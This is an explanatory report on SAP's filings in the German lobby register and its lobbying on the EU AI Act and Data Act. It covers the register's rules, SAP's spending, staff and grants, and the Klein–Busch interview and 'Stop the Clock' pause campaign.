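# SAP's German lobby register entry and its push to change the EU AI Act

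## The German lobby register and the EU rules in dispute

SAP SE, based in Walldorf in south-western Germany, is Europe's largest software company. Companies use its programs to manage their accounts, purchasing, warehouses and personnel. SAP builds AI functions into those programs, which makes it a provider of AI systems under EU law. Many of these functions run on language models trained by other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so SAP is also their customer.

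Two EU laws affect SAP's business. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, and the Data Act (Regulation 2023/2854) covers access to data and switching between cloud providers. In July 2025, SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, publicly called for a revision of the AI rules. Companies also lobby privately, through letters and meetings. Since 2022, Germany has required companies that lobby the federal parliament or government to file a public record in its lobby register (Lobbyregister).

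### Who has to register

Germany set up its lobby register later than Canada, the United States and the EU, which have had theirs since 1989, 1995 and 2011 respectively, according to *Bericht der registerführenden Stelle nach § 9 Absatz 1 des Lobbyregistergesetzes* (Heyer, Meyer zu Heringdorf and colleagues, 2025), the first report of the office that keeps the German register. From 1972, the Bundestag, the German parliament, had only a voluntary list of associations. Its *Lobbyregistergesetz* (2021) made registration compulsory from 1 January 2022.

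The German lobby register law defines lobbying as any contact that aims to influence, directly or indirectly, the decisions of the Bundestag, its members and parliamentary groups, or the federal government. Contact with members' staff also counts. In the ministries, the law covers contact with officials from the minister down to the heads of division. Conversations with lower-ranking officials, or with agencies that report to a ministry, do not appear in the register.

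A company must register if its lobbying is regular or meant to last, if it has made more than 30 separate contacts within three months, or if it pays somebody else to lobby. Firms that lobby for others as a business must also register. The official guide, *Handbuch für Interessenvertreterinnen und Interessenvertreter zur Eintragung in das Lobbyregister* (Heyer, Meyer zu Heringdorf et al., 2024), sets a low threshold for regular lobbying, at about the third contact.

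Answering a ministry's request for facts or expertise does not oblige a company to register, and neither does appearing at a public committee hearing. Statements to the general public count as lobbying contacts only if they expressly address one of the people or bodies that the law covers, as an open letter to a named minister does. A newspaper interview normally does not, so an executive can campaign in the press for a change in the law without reporting it in the register.

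### What an entry contains

In its first form, the register mostly recorded who lobbied, for whom, and with how much money. SAP's last entry under those rules, the Bundestag's *SAP SE* (2024), reveals little about the content of its lobbying. It lists 44 areas of interest, including EU legislation, agriculture and culture, and describes a regular exchange of information with the government and members of parliament, but it doesn't name any specific law as a target.

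In June 2023 the three governing parties introduced a bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lobbyregistergesetzes* (Bundestag, 2023), to tighten the law's scope and disclosure duties. Parliament passed the reform that October, and it took effect on 1 March 2024. Lobbyists already in the register had until 30 June to make their entries comply. In November 2023 the Bundestag's administration listed the new duties for organisations (Bundestag, 2023). The two that matter most for reading SAP's filings require companies to name the laws they want to influence and to report lobbying staff by working time.

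The register calls such a law a regulatory project (Regelungsvorhaben). It can be a law in force, a draft, or a law that the lobbyist wants but that has not yet been drafted. For each project, the company files a title of up to 100 characters and a description of up to 800, which should state the aim but not the arguments. It must file them before its first contact on the subject. A matter counts as a project when the lobbyist makes a concrete demand about a legal rule. Heyer and colleagues give the example that a general plea to make German companies more competitive need not be listed, but a proposal for a special electricity price for industry must be. By the same test, a company need not list a complaint that Europe regulates AI too heavily, but it must list a request to postpone particular duties. Lobbyists therefore have some room to decide when a complaint has become a demand.

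Companies must also upload written statements and expert opinions that set out their main arguments on a listed project once they have sent them to at least one recipient in the Bundestag or the government. They must do this by the end of the quarter and add the date and the type of recipient, such as the name of the ministry. The duty applies whatever form the document takes, and an email that points to a paper on the company's own website is enough. Papers for a ministry's formal consultation or a committee hearing are exempt because the ministry or the Bundestag publishes them elsewhere. Conversations are also exempt and need no minutes, so a company can lobby extensively by telephone without any documents appearing in its entry.

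The figures for staff need some care. Before the reform a company gave a head count in bands of ten (SAP's old entry has "31 to 40"). It now gives full-time equivalents, or FTE:

FTE of one employee = hours spent on lobbying ÷ hours of a full-time job

The company adds up the results for all these employees. Someone who lobbies for 20 hours in a 40-hour week counts as 0.5. Colleagues who do research or draft papers for the lobbyists also count, but those who only book rooms do not. Anyone who spends less than ten percent of their own working time on lobbying is not counted. Someone who works 20 hours a week and lobbies for two of them therefore meets the threshold and adds 0.05 to the total. The company may estimate the shares in good faith.

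Because of this change of unit, the earlier and later figures are not directly comparable. Thirty-five people who each lobby one day a week count as 7.00 FTE, so a company's figure could fall by four fifths in 2024 even if the same people were doing the same work.

Spending includes those employees' pay in proportion to the time they spend lobbying, plus office costs, travel, events, outside advisers and legal opinions. It also includes the share of a company's trade association fees that the association spends on lobbying, but not general product advertising. The company enters an exact sum and the register publishes a €10,000 band, so €39,510 appears as "30,001 to 40,000". The register gives one total for the year with no breakdown by subject, so it does not show how much went on the AI Act and how much on, say, tax law.

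Lobbyists must report changes to regulatory projects without delay, but they have until six months after the end of the financial year to report that year's staff and financial figures. They declare all of this themselves and alone are responsible for the content, though the register office may demand proof if an entry is obviously wrong or there are concrete signs of an error. A company that files falsely, late or not at all risks a fine of up to €50,000, or €20,000 if it was negligent. That is not much for the largest lobbyists, whose lobbying budgets Heyer and colleagues put at up to €15 million a year. Publicity may matter more, because the Bundestag publishes serious breaches of its code of conduct in the register. It can then refuse the lobbyist a building pass and should not hear it as a witness in committee.

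### Lobbying Berlin about a law made in Brussels

The German lobby register covers only lobbying of German federal bodies, which is its most important limit in a dispute about EU law. If SAP meets a European commissioner or a member of the European Parliament, the register does not record the meeting, its cost or its aim. Such work falls under the separate EU Transparency Register, which the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission run together and which has its own figures for money and staff. The two sets of figures measure different activities, so subtracting one from the other gives no meaningful result.

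EU laws do enter the German register by another route. The Bundestag's law requires companies to list any regulatory projects at federal or EU level on which they lobby German recipients. Heyer and colleagues use the EU's strategy for retail investors as an example. Anyone who contacts a German minister to shape Germany's position on a possible ban on commission-based financial advice must list that as a project, even if no draft exists yet. National governments sit in the Council, which adopts most EU laws jointly with the European Parliament, so a company can influence an EU decision through a ministry in Berlin.

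A letter from SAP asking a German minister to press for later AI Act deadlines would belong in the register, but the same letter to the Commission would not. If SAP's entry lists the AI Act, SAP has approached somebody in Berlin about it or was about to. The register doesn't list meetings, so it doesn't show how often SAP did so or whom it met. That is unlikely to change soon. The Bundestag news item *Veröffentlichungspflicht von Treffen mit Lobbyisten* (August 2026) reports that the federal government has no plans to make ministers and the heads of ministries publish their meetings with lobbyists. The government pointed to the register and to the "executive footprint", a note in its own bills on what lobbyists contributed to the text.

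### The AI Act

Most duties under the AI Act depend on what a system is for. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, or reading employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The next strictest category, high-risk systems, covers sensitive uses that the Act lists, including hiring, credit scoring and education, and AI that serves as a safety component in products already under EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices. Chatbots and generated images carry a lighter duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Most other software, such as a program that matches invoices to orders, carries hardly any duties. A company with SAP's range has products of this kind as well as high-risk ones, such as a program that ranks job applicants.

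A company's duties depend on its place in the supply chain. Suppose an American laboratory trains a language model, SAP builds it into a tool that ranks applicants, and a car-parts maker uses the tool to hire. SAP is the provider because it puts the system on the market under its own name, and it has the heaviest obligations. It must manage risks, check training data, prepare technical documentation, design the tool to allow human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment before sale. The car-parts maker is the deployer. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep its logs, and inform workers and applicants. If it rebrands the tool or alters it substantially, it takes over the provider's duties. SAP would also be a deployer if it used the tool for its own hiring.

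The laboratory has different duties because it makes a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many tasks and be built into other companies' products. (SAP's filings use the older term "foundation model".) It must document the model, give companies such as SAP the information they need to meet their own obligations, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also, among other things, test for systemic risks and report serious incidents. SAP's interest differs from the laboratory's here, because SAP would find it harder to comply if the laboratory had to share less information.

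The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to begin in four stages. This was the timetable before lawmakers amended it in July 2026:

| Date | Duties due to start |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; basic AI training for staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of new general-purpose AI models; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
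| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining duties, including those for high-risk systems in the listed uses |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products; makers of models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |

The third date was the weak point, and it gave those demanding a pause their most practical argument. The Act states the requirements for high-risk systems in general terms and leaves the detail to European technical standards. A provider that follows those standards can presume that it meets the law. Isabelle Roccia of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, wrote in July 2025 that much work on the standards and guidelines remained. Companies would have a year at best to learn what compliance meant and apply it across their operations and supply chains.

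### The Data Act and the German implementing law

The Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. It gives users of connected products, from cars to factory machines, a right to the data those products generate and lets them share it with other companies. It also restricts unfair contract terms on data sharing between businesses. For a seller of cloud software, the chapter on switching is at least as important. Cloud providers must remove obstacles that keep customers from moving to a competitor, and from January 2027 they may no longer charge for the move.

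Both laws are EU regulations, which apply directly in every member state without national parliaments having to pass them into law. But the AI Act requires each member state to name the authorities that will supervise companies and to set rules on penalties. In Germany, an authority can inspect or fine a company only if a statute authorizes it to, and the implementing act (Durchführungsgesetz) provides that authorization.

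Companies can lobby in Berlin over the matters that such an act lets Germany decide, such as which authority takes charge and how much falls to the federal states. Business groups often ask for "1:1 implementation", meaning that Germany should add no duties of its own to the European ones. But an implementing act cannot move a system out of the high-risk class or postpone a date in the AI Act. The EU would have to amend the regulation itself, and the German government is one of 27 represented in the Council.

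## What SAP's filings disclose

SAP first registered on 28 February 2022, under the number R002180. When SAP edits its entry, the Bundestag keeps the old version and records exactly when it was online, so a reader can follow how SAP reworded its aims. One version, archived in January 2025, was online for only two minutes, so no single version deserves too much weight.

### Spending and staff

SAP files its figures once a year, for the previous year. It entered those for 2025, the year of Klein's interview, in the register in March 2026.

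| Financial year | Spending on lobbying | Staff | Version of the entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | €2.20–2.21 million | 31–40 people | Bundestag, February 2024 |
| 2023 | €1.97–1.98 million | 4.46 FTE | Bundestag, February 2025 |
| 2024 | €1.44–1.45 million | 3.60 FTE | Bundestag, February 2026 |
| 2025 | €1.59–1.60 million | 2.98 FTE | Bundestag, September 2026 |

The apparent drop in staff after 2022 is at least partly due to the change of unit. The staff figures from 2023 on are comparable, and they fell by a third in two years. Spending fell by about 27 percent in 2024 and rose by about 10 percent in 2025. SAP reported less staff time and only moderately more money for lobbying Berlin in 2025, the year its chief executive publicly attacked the EU's AI rules.

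SAP's reported lobbying spending works out to about €400,000 per full-time post in 2024 and about €535,000 in 2025. Salaries alone are unlikely to explain these amounts. Other costs, such as events or association fees, may have raised the total in 2025.

In September 2026 SAP listed ten regulatory projects, two of which concern the AI Act. The others range from working hours to waste heat from data centres. The entry has no separate spending figure for AI, so the share of the money that went to it can't be determined from the entry.

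SAP also names 29 people who lobby for it directly, which seems like a lot for 2.98 FTE. If they did all the work, they would average about a tenth of a full-time job each, or roughly four hours a week, but the work is probably spread much less evenly. For example, two people lobbying four days a week and 14 lobbying half a day a week would add up to 3.0 FTE (1.6 plus 1.4). The other 13 could each stay below the ten percent threshold and add nothing to the total, but still be listed. Colleagues who only draft papers can add to the FTE figure without being listed.

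The list and the FTE figure also cover different periods, since the list shows who lobbied for SAP in September 2026 and the FTE figure is for 2025. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the list grew from 22 names to 29 while the FTE figure beside it fell from 4.46 to 3.60, so the number of names is a poor guide to how much lobbying SAP does.

Adding these totals to those in the EU Transparency Register could count some costs twice, such as the fee to an association that lobbies in both Berlin and Brussels.

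### Lobbyists and memberships

Five of the 29 people, including Klein, sit on SAP's executive board. SAP has thus declared that Klein, who gave the July 2025 interview, also lobbies the German government or parliament directly. The entry doesn't show whom he met or whether he ever raised the AI Act.

Lobbyists must also disclose certain earlier public posts. The best-known name in SAP's entry is Mario Brandenburg, who was parliamentary state secretary, a rank similar to junior minister, at the Federal Ministry of Education and Research until November 2024. SAP had listed him as a lobbyist by February 2026. Another lobbyist worked in the office of a deputy leader of the conservative parliamentary group (CDU/CSU) until March 2024, and a third worked for the Foreign Office or one of its agencies until October 2025. The entry does not list which subjects each lobbyist works on, so it can't show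 whether any of the three worked on AI.

According to the entry, SAP lobbies only in its own interest and does the work itself. It also belongs to many associations that lobby for their members. The September 2026 list of memberships has 49 lines, up from 37 in February, and includes one data protection society twice. Among the associations are the digital industry groups Bitkom and eco, the machinery association VDMA, and business forums close to the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the Greens. When Bitkom lobbies a ministry on the AI Act, its demands belong in Bitkom's own entry. SAP's entry would show the membership and include part of the fee in the yearly total, without listing it separately.

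### What SAP wants on the AI Act

SAP filed its first regulatory projects on 28 June 2024, two days before the deadline for lobbyists already in the register. In the first version of its AI item, *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (Lobbyregister, 2024), SAP asked Germany to clear up ambiguities when implementing the Act, especially where it interacts with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Data Act. It also asked for consistency with existing rules, a practical approach and 1:1 implementation. Hardly any company would disagree with these requests, none of which would weaken the Act itself.

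By 18 February 2025 SAP had rewritten the item and named it after the German implementing act. The version the Bundestag published that day keeps the old requests and adds a call for a "sensible" division of responsibilities along the AI technology stack, the chain from the underlying model to the finished application. SAP wants providers of AI systems, users of those systems, and providers of foundation models to share the duties. It also asks for sensible requirements for foundation model providers and clear definitions of what the law covers.

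This is the most informative passage on AI in the filings, because it concerns SAP's position between the model makers and its customers. SAP would gain if model makers had to document more, and also if customers carried more of the responsibility for how they use a tool. SAP also states that its lobbying reflects the circumstances of its customers in more than 25 industries, but their interests could conflict with its own over how much of that responsibility they carry. A reader can infer SAP's interest from its business, but the word "sensible" leaves open which way the company wants to move any particular duty.

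The item's title also doesn't match its content. The EU regulation sets out who has which duties, so a German implementing act cannot redistribute them. SAP may have used the item to also cover talks in Berlin about the EU law, or it may have reused text from its earlier lobbying on the regulation. Both explanations are guesses, and nothing in the entry makes one more likely than the other.

In the version that the Bundestag published on 26 February 2026, SAP replaced the reference to an economics ministry draft of December 2024 with one to a new draft from the ministry for digital affairs, dated 10 February 2026. It left the description of its aims unchanged, and that text was still identical in September 2026. SAP's written aim on the AI Act was thus word for word the same five months before Klein's interview of 13 July 2025 and seven months after it. SAP could have filed something different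 in between and withdrawn it, as it did with the Data Act.

### From 1:1 implementation to suspending the Data Act

SAP went much further on the Data Act. On 21 January 2025, in the Lobbyregister's *Data Act der Europäischen Union* (2025), the company still asked only for practical implementation in German law without additional duties. On 17 February it changed its aim in the Lobbyregister to the suspension, revision or abolition ("Abschaffung") of the whole EU law. About 25 hours later, on the afternoon of 18 February, SAP removed abolition and kept "suspension and revision".

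It's unclear why SAP replaced the one-day version. Somebody at the company may have entered a position it had not agreed on, or a colleague may have found the word too blunt for a public register. The milder text is also a radical demand. In under a month, SAP went from asking Germany to add nothing to the Data Act to asking for the Act itself to be stopped.

SAP argues that the rules overregulate and put Germany and the EU at a competitive disadvantage. It singles out the law's rules on switching between cloud providers and on data sharing between businesses. SAP has a clear commercial interest in the switching rules because it sells cloud software, and making it cheaper for customers to leave can reduce its revenue or bargaining power. Its complaint may still be valid, since badly designed switching rules could burden a provider without helping its customers.

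By 26 February 2026, SAP had changed its demand to "revision or clarifications" of the Data Act. The act had by then applied for more than five months, and suspending it may have seemed less realistic than before it began to apply. SAP also added a separate project on the German act implementing the Data Act, in which it asks for 1:1 implementation and opposes splitting supervision among many German authorities.

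### No request to pause the AI Act

SAP did not ask for a pause of the AI Act in the February 2025, February 2026 or September 2026 versions of its entry. The register's format doesn't explain this, since SAP made similar requests about other laws. It asked for a "suspension" in the Data Act item, and in another project it asked lawmakers to postpone a reporting duty under Germany's Energy Efficiency Act to 1 January 2025. SAP sent a two-page statement on the reporting duty to members of parliament, parliamentary groups and two ministries in April 2024, and uploaded it to the register.

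This is fairly good evidence that pausing the AI Act was not among SAP's declared aims in Berlin at those three points, but weaker evidence of what its lobbyists said in conversation. SAP doesn't always keep its descriptions up to date. In mid-February 2025, the entry still included a request to postpone the energy duty to 1 January 2025, though that date had passed. The AI Act text may therefore have stayed the same for a year and a half because SAP's position didn't change, or because SAP neglected to update it.

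The gap is widest for the Digital Omnibus, the EU package that changed the AI Act in July 2026. SAP added it as a project on 26 February 2026, about three months after the Commission had proposed it. The Lobbyregister's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that the package revises EU laws, aligns them with one another and makes them less bureaucratic, and that it mainly concerns the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the GDPR. This two-sentence description uses fewer than 200 of the 800 characters available and doesn't state what SAP wants. The reference to less bureaucracy suggests that SAP approves of the package in general, but the description would fit a request to a minister for later deadlines, narrower high-risk categories or lighter documentation.

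Neither the February 2025 nor the September 2026 version of SAP's register entry has a statement filed under the AI Act or the Digital Omnibus. The February 2025 version had two statements, one on the energy duty and one on sustainability reporting. The Bundestag published two others with the September 2026 version. One is six pages on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, which SAP sent to the Federal Chancellery on 22 June 2026. The other is one page on telecommunications law, which SAP sent to members of parliament on 14 June.

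SAP may still have put its views on AI in writing, either in a paper for a ministry's formal consultation, which it would not have to upload, or by writing to the Commission. But its requests on AI are much less specific than those in its other projects. On the Cyber Resilience Act, SAP names an exemption for contracts between businesses, and on sustainability reporting it lists five separate changes. If a later change in the law matched its requests on AI, no one could say that SAP had asked for that change.

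### Cloud policy and public grants

A sovereign cloud keeps data and operations under the legal and technical control of a chosen country or region. None of the three versions lists it as a separate regulatory project. Cloud policy appears in two places in SAP's filings, in a complaint about the Data Act's switching rules and in the list of public grants.

Lobbyists have to disclose the public money they receive. For 2025, SAP reported 16 grants of more than €10,000, giving each amount as a €10,000 range. They total between €37.39 million and €37.55 million. The 13 grants in the entry for 2023 total €2.33–2.46 million, so the sum grew roughly fifteenfold in two years, almost entirely because of a single project.

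| Grants to SAP for 2025 | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| ApeiroRA (cloud infrastructure, part of IPCEI-CIS) | €30.48–30.49 million |
| Factory-X (data sharing in manufacturing) | €4.39–4.40 million |
| 14 other grants | €2.52–2.66 million |
| All 16 grants | €37.39–37.55 million |

Twelve member states and more than 150 partners take part in IPCEI-CIS, a European programme for cloud infrastructure and services. SAP describes it as the EU's central digital policy project and as a way to strengthen Europe's digital sovereignty. The partners want to build a network in which the services of several cloud providers work together. Germany's economics ministry pays SAP's grant.

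The grants pay for projects, and nothing in the entry suggests that SAP spent any of the money on lobbying. The entry also contains no evidence that the €1.6 million of lobbying led to the €37 million of grants. The grants do show that the German government funds SAP's cloud work as well as being a target of its lobbying. SAP takes public money to help build a cloud with many providers while asking for changes to the Data Act rules meant to make switching between them easier. These positions are compatible if SAP objects to how the law regulates switching and supports common technical standards, but its filing is too short to tell.

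Siemens and SAP lead Factory-X, with 47 partners and support from the economics ministry. The partners are building an open system through which factory equipment suppliers and factory operators can exchange data, starting with eleven applications. It draws on Catena-X, a similar network that began in the car industry. SAP received about €5.5 million in total in grants for these two networks and two others, in aviation and chemicals.

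SAP thus has a business interest in data sharing between companies, the second area of the Data Act that it wants revised. It helps build voluntary data-sharing systems while objecting to some of the rules that require companies to share data. Through Factory-X, SAP and Siemens were already working together on industrial data in the year their chief executives gave their joint interview. SAP's entry does not show whether the two companies coordinated their lobbying.

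## What Klein, Busch and the pause campaign asked for

Klein made his best-known criticism of the EU's AI rules in a joint interview with Siemens chief executive Roland Busch, which the German daily *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published in July 2025. Revill (2025) reported for Reuters on 13 July, in *Siemens and SAP call for EU to revise its AI regulations*, that both men said the EU needed a new legal framework that would support new technology instead of hindering it. They talked about rather different details.

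### The July 2025 interview

Busch's criticism was sharper. He called the AI Act a key reason Europe is lagging, and complained of rules that overlap and sometimes contradict each other. He also called the Data Act "toxic" for developing digital business models. Revill attributes neither remark to Klein.

Klein spoke mainly about infrastructure. He said a shortage of it was not Europe's main problem and warned against simply copying the United States by putting large sums into data centres. osna.fm's *EU AI Rules Need a Reboot, Say Tech Giants* reports his evidence that SAP had not seen a lack of data centre capacity hinder any customer's AI project. He saw the point of Stargate, the large American data centre programme, for developing language models, but didn't think Europe should follow blindly. The EU had similar plans for five "AI gigafactories", each needing at least 100,000 chips,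 according to Euronews (2026).

According to Techzine, Klein cited the Chinese company DeepSeek to argue that language models are rapidly becoming commonplace, and said Europe would gain more from applying AI. This view suits SAP, which buys models from others and sells applications, so it benefits if models become cheap and interchangeable. Klein may still be right, but a European company that trains its own models would probably give computing power a higher priority.

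Both executives wanted the EU to reform its data rules before it invested in data centres. BusinessToday's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025), an English version of the interview, prints several of Revill's paraphrases as direct quotations and attributes this demand to Klein alone.

### What Siemens wants from the Data Act

Busch's remarks on data sound like a call to open it up. He told the newspaper that Europe was sitting on "a treasure trove of data" that it could not yet tap. A week later he made a similar appeal, saying Germany must use the data held across its industrial companies (Gallu and Crook, 2025, *Siemens CEO says Germany has big industrial data set for AI push*).

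Siemens (2026) makes different, more specific requests in its position paper on the Digital Omnibus, filed in the German lobby register. It wants the EU to repeal the requirement that manufacturers transfer product data they have collected, and to leave such matters to contracts between businesses. It also wants better protection for trade secrets and a guarantee that manufacturers can use the data to improve products and develop new business models.

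If a factory buys a machine that records its own vibrations and temperature, the Data Act lets the factory demand that data and pass it to an independent repair firm. The manufacturer needs a contract with the factory to use the data itself. Supporters of the law can argue that this releases the treasure Busch described, because the data no longer sits with one company. In Siemens's view, the manufacturer has paid for the sensors and must now hand over the results, which may contain trade secrets. The two sides disagree about who should control industrial data, and the word "toxic" comes from the manufacturers' side.

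SAP's position is a little different because it sells software, not factory machines. If customers can obtain their machine data and feed it into SAP's programs, SAP may gain from the rule Siemens wants to repeal. The two companies' interests are closer on the rules for switching between cloud providers. Siemens asks for an exemption for industrial software that it runs for customers over the internet, and SAP also objects to the rules in its register entry.

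### Klein's statements before and after the interview

Klein had argued against the EU's approach since at least the autumn of 2024. During a visit to Silicon Valley, he told the *Financial Times* that he was "totally against regulating the technology" (quoted in Thakur, *SAP Chief warns EU against over-regulating Artificial Intelligence*). He said European companies would be at a massive disadvantage if Europe restricted the use of data for developing AI and the United States did not. Digi.no's *SAP-sjefen advarer EU mot overregulering av KI* (1 October 2024) reports that he proposed regulating the outcome of the technology instead, meaning its effects on businesses and users.

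He repeated the point on the American business channel CNBC on 22 October 2024. He said that AI had to deliver the right outcome for employees and society, but that regulating the technology itself would make it hard for European start-ups to compete with American and Chinese ones. NBC DFW's *SAP boss warns against regulating AI* reported these remarks.

The AI Act already does much of what Klein asked for, since most of its duties depend on how a system is used. The main exceptions are the duties for makers of general-purpose models, which apply however the model is used.

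Klein may have meant a different contrast, between checks before sale and penalties after harm. The Act relies heavily on checks before sale, so a provider has to examine its training data and document its tool before any applicant is harmed. A law that punished only bad outcomes would spare honest companies a lot of paperwork, but somebody would have to discover the harm first. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection and can't tell whether the program marks down everyone over fifty. Klein does not explain in his published remarks how regulating outcomes would deal with such cases.

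His next major statement on the subject came in May 2026, when he and Busch signed an opinion piece with the heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral AI and Nokia. According to ASML (2026), it ran in newspapers in eight countries. The text, which Ericsson published as *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*, asks the EU to simplify its digital rules, replacing "rigid, detailed requirements" with "agile guardrails". It doesn't name the AI Act or the Data Act, but it asks the EU to preserve "contractual freedom" for creating data spaces and protecting intellectual property. Siemens used the same phrase a month later when it asked for an end to mandatory data transfers, a demand newspaper readers were unlikely to infer from the phrase.

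The seven companies also set up a standing group, the European Tech Creators, with regular access to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The Next Web's *Europe's biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* reports criticism that the Commission is too close to the companies it regulates, especially after von der Leyen made the chairman of Siemens her special envoy for industrial AI. The Commission saw no conflict of interest and said the post was unpaid. Busch attended the group's meeting with von der Leyen, but Klein does not appear in the photograph of it in Ericsson's *European tech creators issue wake-up call on digital competitiveness* (2026).

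In these statements, from October 2024 to May 2026, Klein asked for less regulation, a different kind of regulation and a new framework, but not for a pause of the AI Act. SAP's register entry does not request a pause either.

### The "Stop the Clock" letter

The request for a pause came from other companies. On 3 July 2025, ten days before the Reuters report, the EU AI Champions Initiative published an open letter titled "Stop the Clock" to von der Leyen and three other commissioners. The initiative is led by General Catalyst, a US venture capital firm, and brings together European companies that want faster adoption of AI. It started with more than 60 companies at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and now claims more than 110 supporting organisations.

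The letter asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" before key obligations took effect. It covered two sets of duties:

| Duties | Original start | Start after a two-year pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose AI models | August 2025 | August 2027 |
| High-risk systems in the listed uses | August 2026 | August 2028 |

The signatories complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and pointed out that guidelines and standards were still under development. Companies were waiting for a code of practice meant to help them comply with the rules for general-purpose models. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it had been due in early May. The signatories wanted the two-year pause to allow time to prepare properly and simplify the rules.

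The letter came only 30 days before the duties on general-purpose models were to start. This was very late to request a postponement, because changing the date needed a Commission proposal and the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council. The duties on high-risk systems were still 13 months away, so postponing them was much more realistic.

Press reports disagree about who signed. The initiative's own list has 58 names, while Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* counts 46 chief executives and Pinsent Masons counts 50 business leaders. More people probably signed after the first reports. Neither SAP nor Siemens is on the list. Christian Bruch of Siemens Energy is, but his company has been separate since Siemens spun it off in 2020. SAP could support the initiative without having signed, since supporters outnumber signatories by almost two to one, but it is unclear whether it does.

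Two of the signatories, Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, train their own models and would have gained directly from a delay of the duties for model makers. Most of the others mainly use AI or build it into products, among them Lufthansa, the supermarket chain Carrefour, the sugar producer Südzucker and the puzzle maker Ravensburger. Celonis and Personio, two German sellers of business software, also signed, so SAP's industry alone does not explain its absence.

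Reuters says the letter that Busch declined to sign came from companies including Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet. Neither is on the list of signatories, who call themselves leaders of European companies. Reuters may have confused two campaigns, or Busch may have been talking about a different letter. Whether US companies were behind the letter matters politically because, according to Euronews, opponents of simplification often dismiss it as "US lobbying" and ignore what European companies say.

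In both accounts of the interview, Busch's reason was that the proposal did not go far enough. According to osna.fm's fuller account, he wanted the EU to change the law's substance while the process was stopped, not just bring in a stricter version of the same law later.

If Busch meant the "Stop the Clock" letter, his objection was a little unfair, since the letter also asked for simplification during the pause. But the letter specifies only the two-year delay. It mentions "detailed proposals" without setting any out, so the Commission could have granted the full delay and left every duty unchanged. If Busch feared that outcome, his objection is reasonable.

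Neither Revill nor osna.fm explains why Klein did not sign. One possible motive, which Siemens did not stress, is that a pause for general-purpose models would also have delayed the information SAP needs from model makers. This motive is a guess, and Klein may just have shared Busch's view.

### The trade associations

Bitkom, to which SAP belongs, asked for changes to the AI Act itself. Its register project *Anpassung des AI Acts*, filed on 18 July 2025, calls for an "innovation-friendly" and practical simplification. The filing includes a 19-page paper that Bitkom sent to recipients in the Bundestag on 17 June, so Bitkom was already lobbying the Bundestag for a revision before the open letter or the interview appeared. SAP may not have agreed with all 19 pages, since an association with many members has to compromise.

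Bitkom also lobbied on how Germany should apply the Act. When the federal cabinet approved the implementing law on 11 February 2026, Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, said that law would determine whether the AI Act became a project for innovation or for bureaucracy in Germany. He pointed in Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026) to the many federal, state and sector authorities that already share responsibility. SAP makes a similar complaint about supervision under the Data Act.

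ZVEI (2025), a June 2025 paper by the association of the German electrical and digital industry, gives the most concrete support for Busch's charge of contradictory rules. ZVEI says the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation define a safety component differently, so a manufacturer could have to classify the same part as a safety component under one law but not the other, within a single risk assessment. The classification matters because AI in a safety component can fall into the high-risk class. ZVEI also complains that, almost a year after making a first proposal in July 2024, the Commission had not finished its work on how the Act fits with the EU directive on radio equipment.

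### Whether the AI Act was holding Europe back

In July 2025, only the AI Act's bans on certain practices and its duty to train staff applied. When Klein spoke to the *Financial Times* in October 2024, none of the Act's duties applied. The Data Act did not apply until September 2025. If these laws were already holding companies back, it must have been because of what companies expected.

That is quite possible. A company that wants to sell a tool for ranking applicants in August 2026 has to design much of it in 2025. It must decide which records of the training data to keep, what the tool should log and how a recruiter can overrule it. If the technical standards arrive in the spring of 2026 and require other tests, the company has to redo some of the work. Waiting would avoid this but delay the product. *Regeln, die beflügeln?*, a paper by Kuntze, Bäumchen and Zins for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung,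 a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, argues that the risk of high fines also puts companies off new business models and leads them to develop products that use little data.

Late standards are a better argument for delaying the AI Act than for revising it. If companies can't prepare because details are missing, the EU can supply the details and give them time to adapt without changing the rules. A revision could even add to the uncertainty for a while, because companies would not know which version of the law to prepare for. Those that had started early might have spent money on duties that no longer existed. But a delay would not remove contradictions such as the two definitions of a safety component, so Busch had a stronger case on those than the pause campaign did.

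Neither problem shows that the Act is a *key* reason for Europe's lag. The United States was ahead in AI before the Act entered into force in August 2024. The executives' own 2026 opinion piece lists several other causes that changing the Act would not alter, including fragmented markets, subsidised competitors and merger rules that keep European companies small. Changing the Act would not alter the American lead in buying chips either. The Next Web cites Christophe Fouquet, head of the chip equipment maker ASML, as saying that the United States buys 80 percent of the world's most advanced chips.

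Klein's point about start-ups is also weaker than it seems, because the AI Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market. An American competitor has to meet the same requirements when it sells in Europe. A European start-up still has a disadvantage, because its first customers are usually at home, while the American one can grow under lighter rules and deal with the Act later. The size of that disadvantage depends on the product, and it should be small for the many systems outside the high-risk class.

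Products that companies had cancelled, delayed or moved abroad because of the Act would be better evidence, but neither account of the interview gives an example. In April 2026 Busch warned that AI investment would go to the United States and China unless the EU changed its rules (The Star, *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules*, 2026). He wants the rules changed, so he had good reason to make this forecast whether or not Siemens would act on it.

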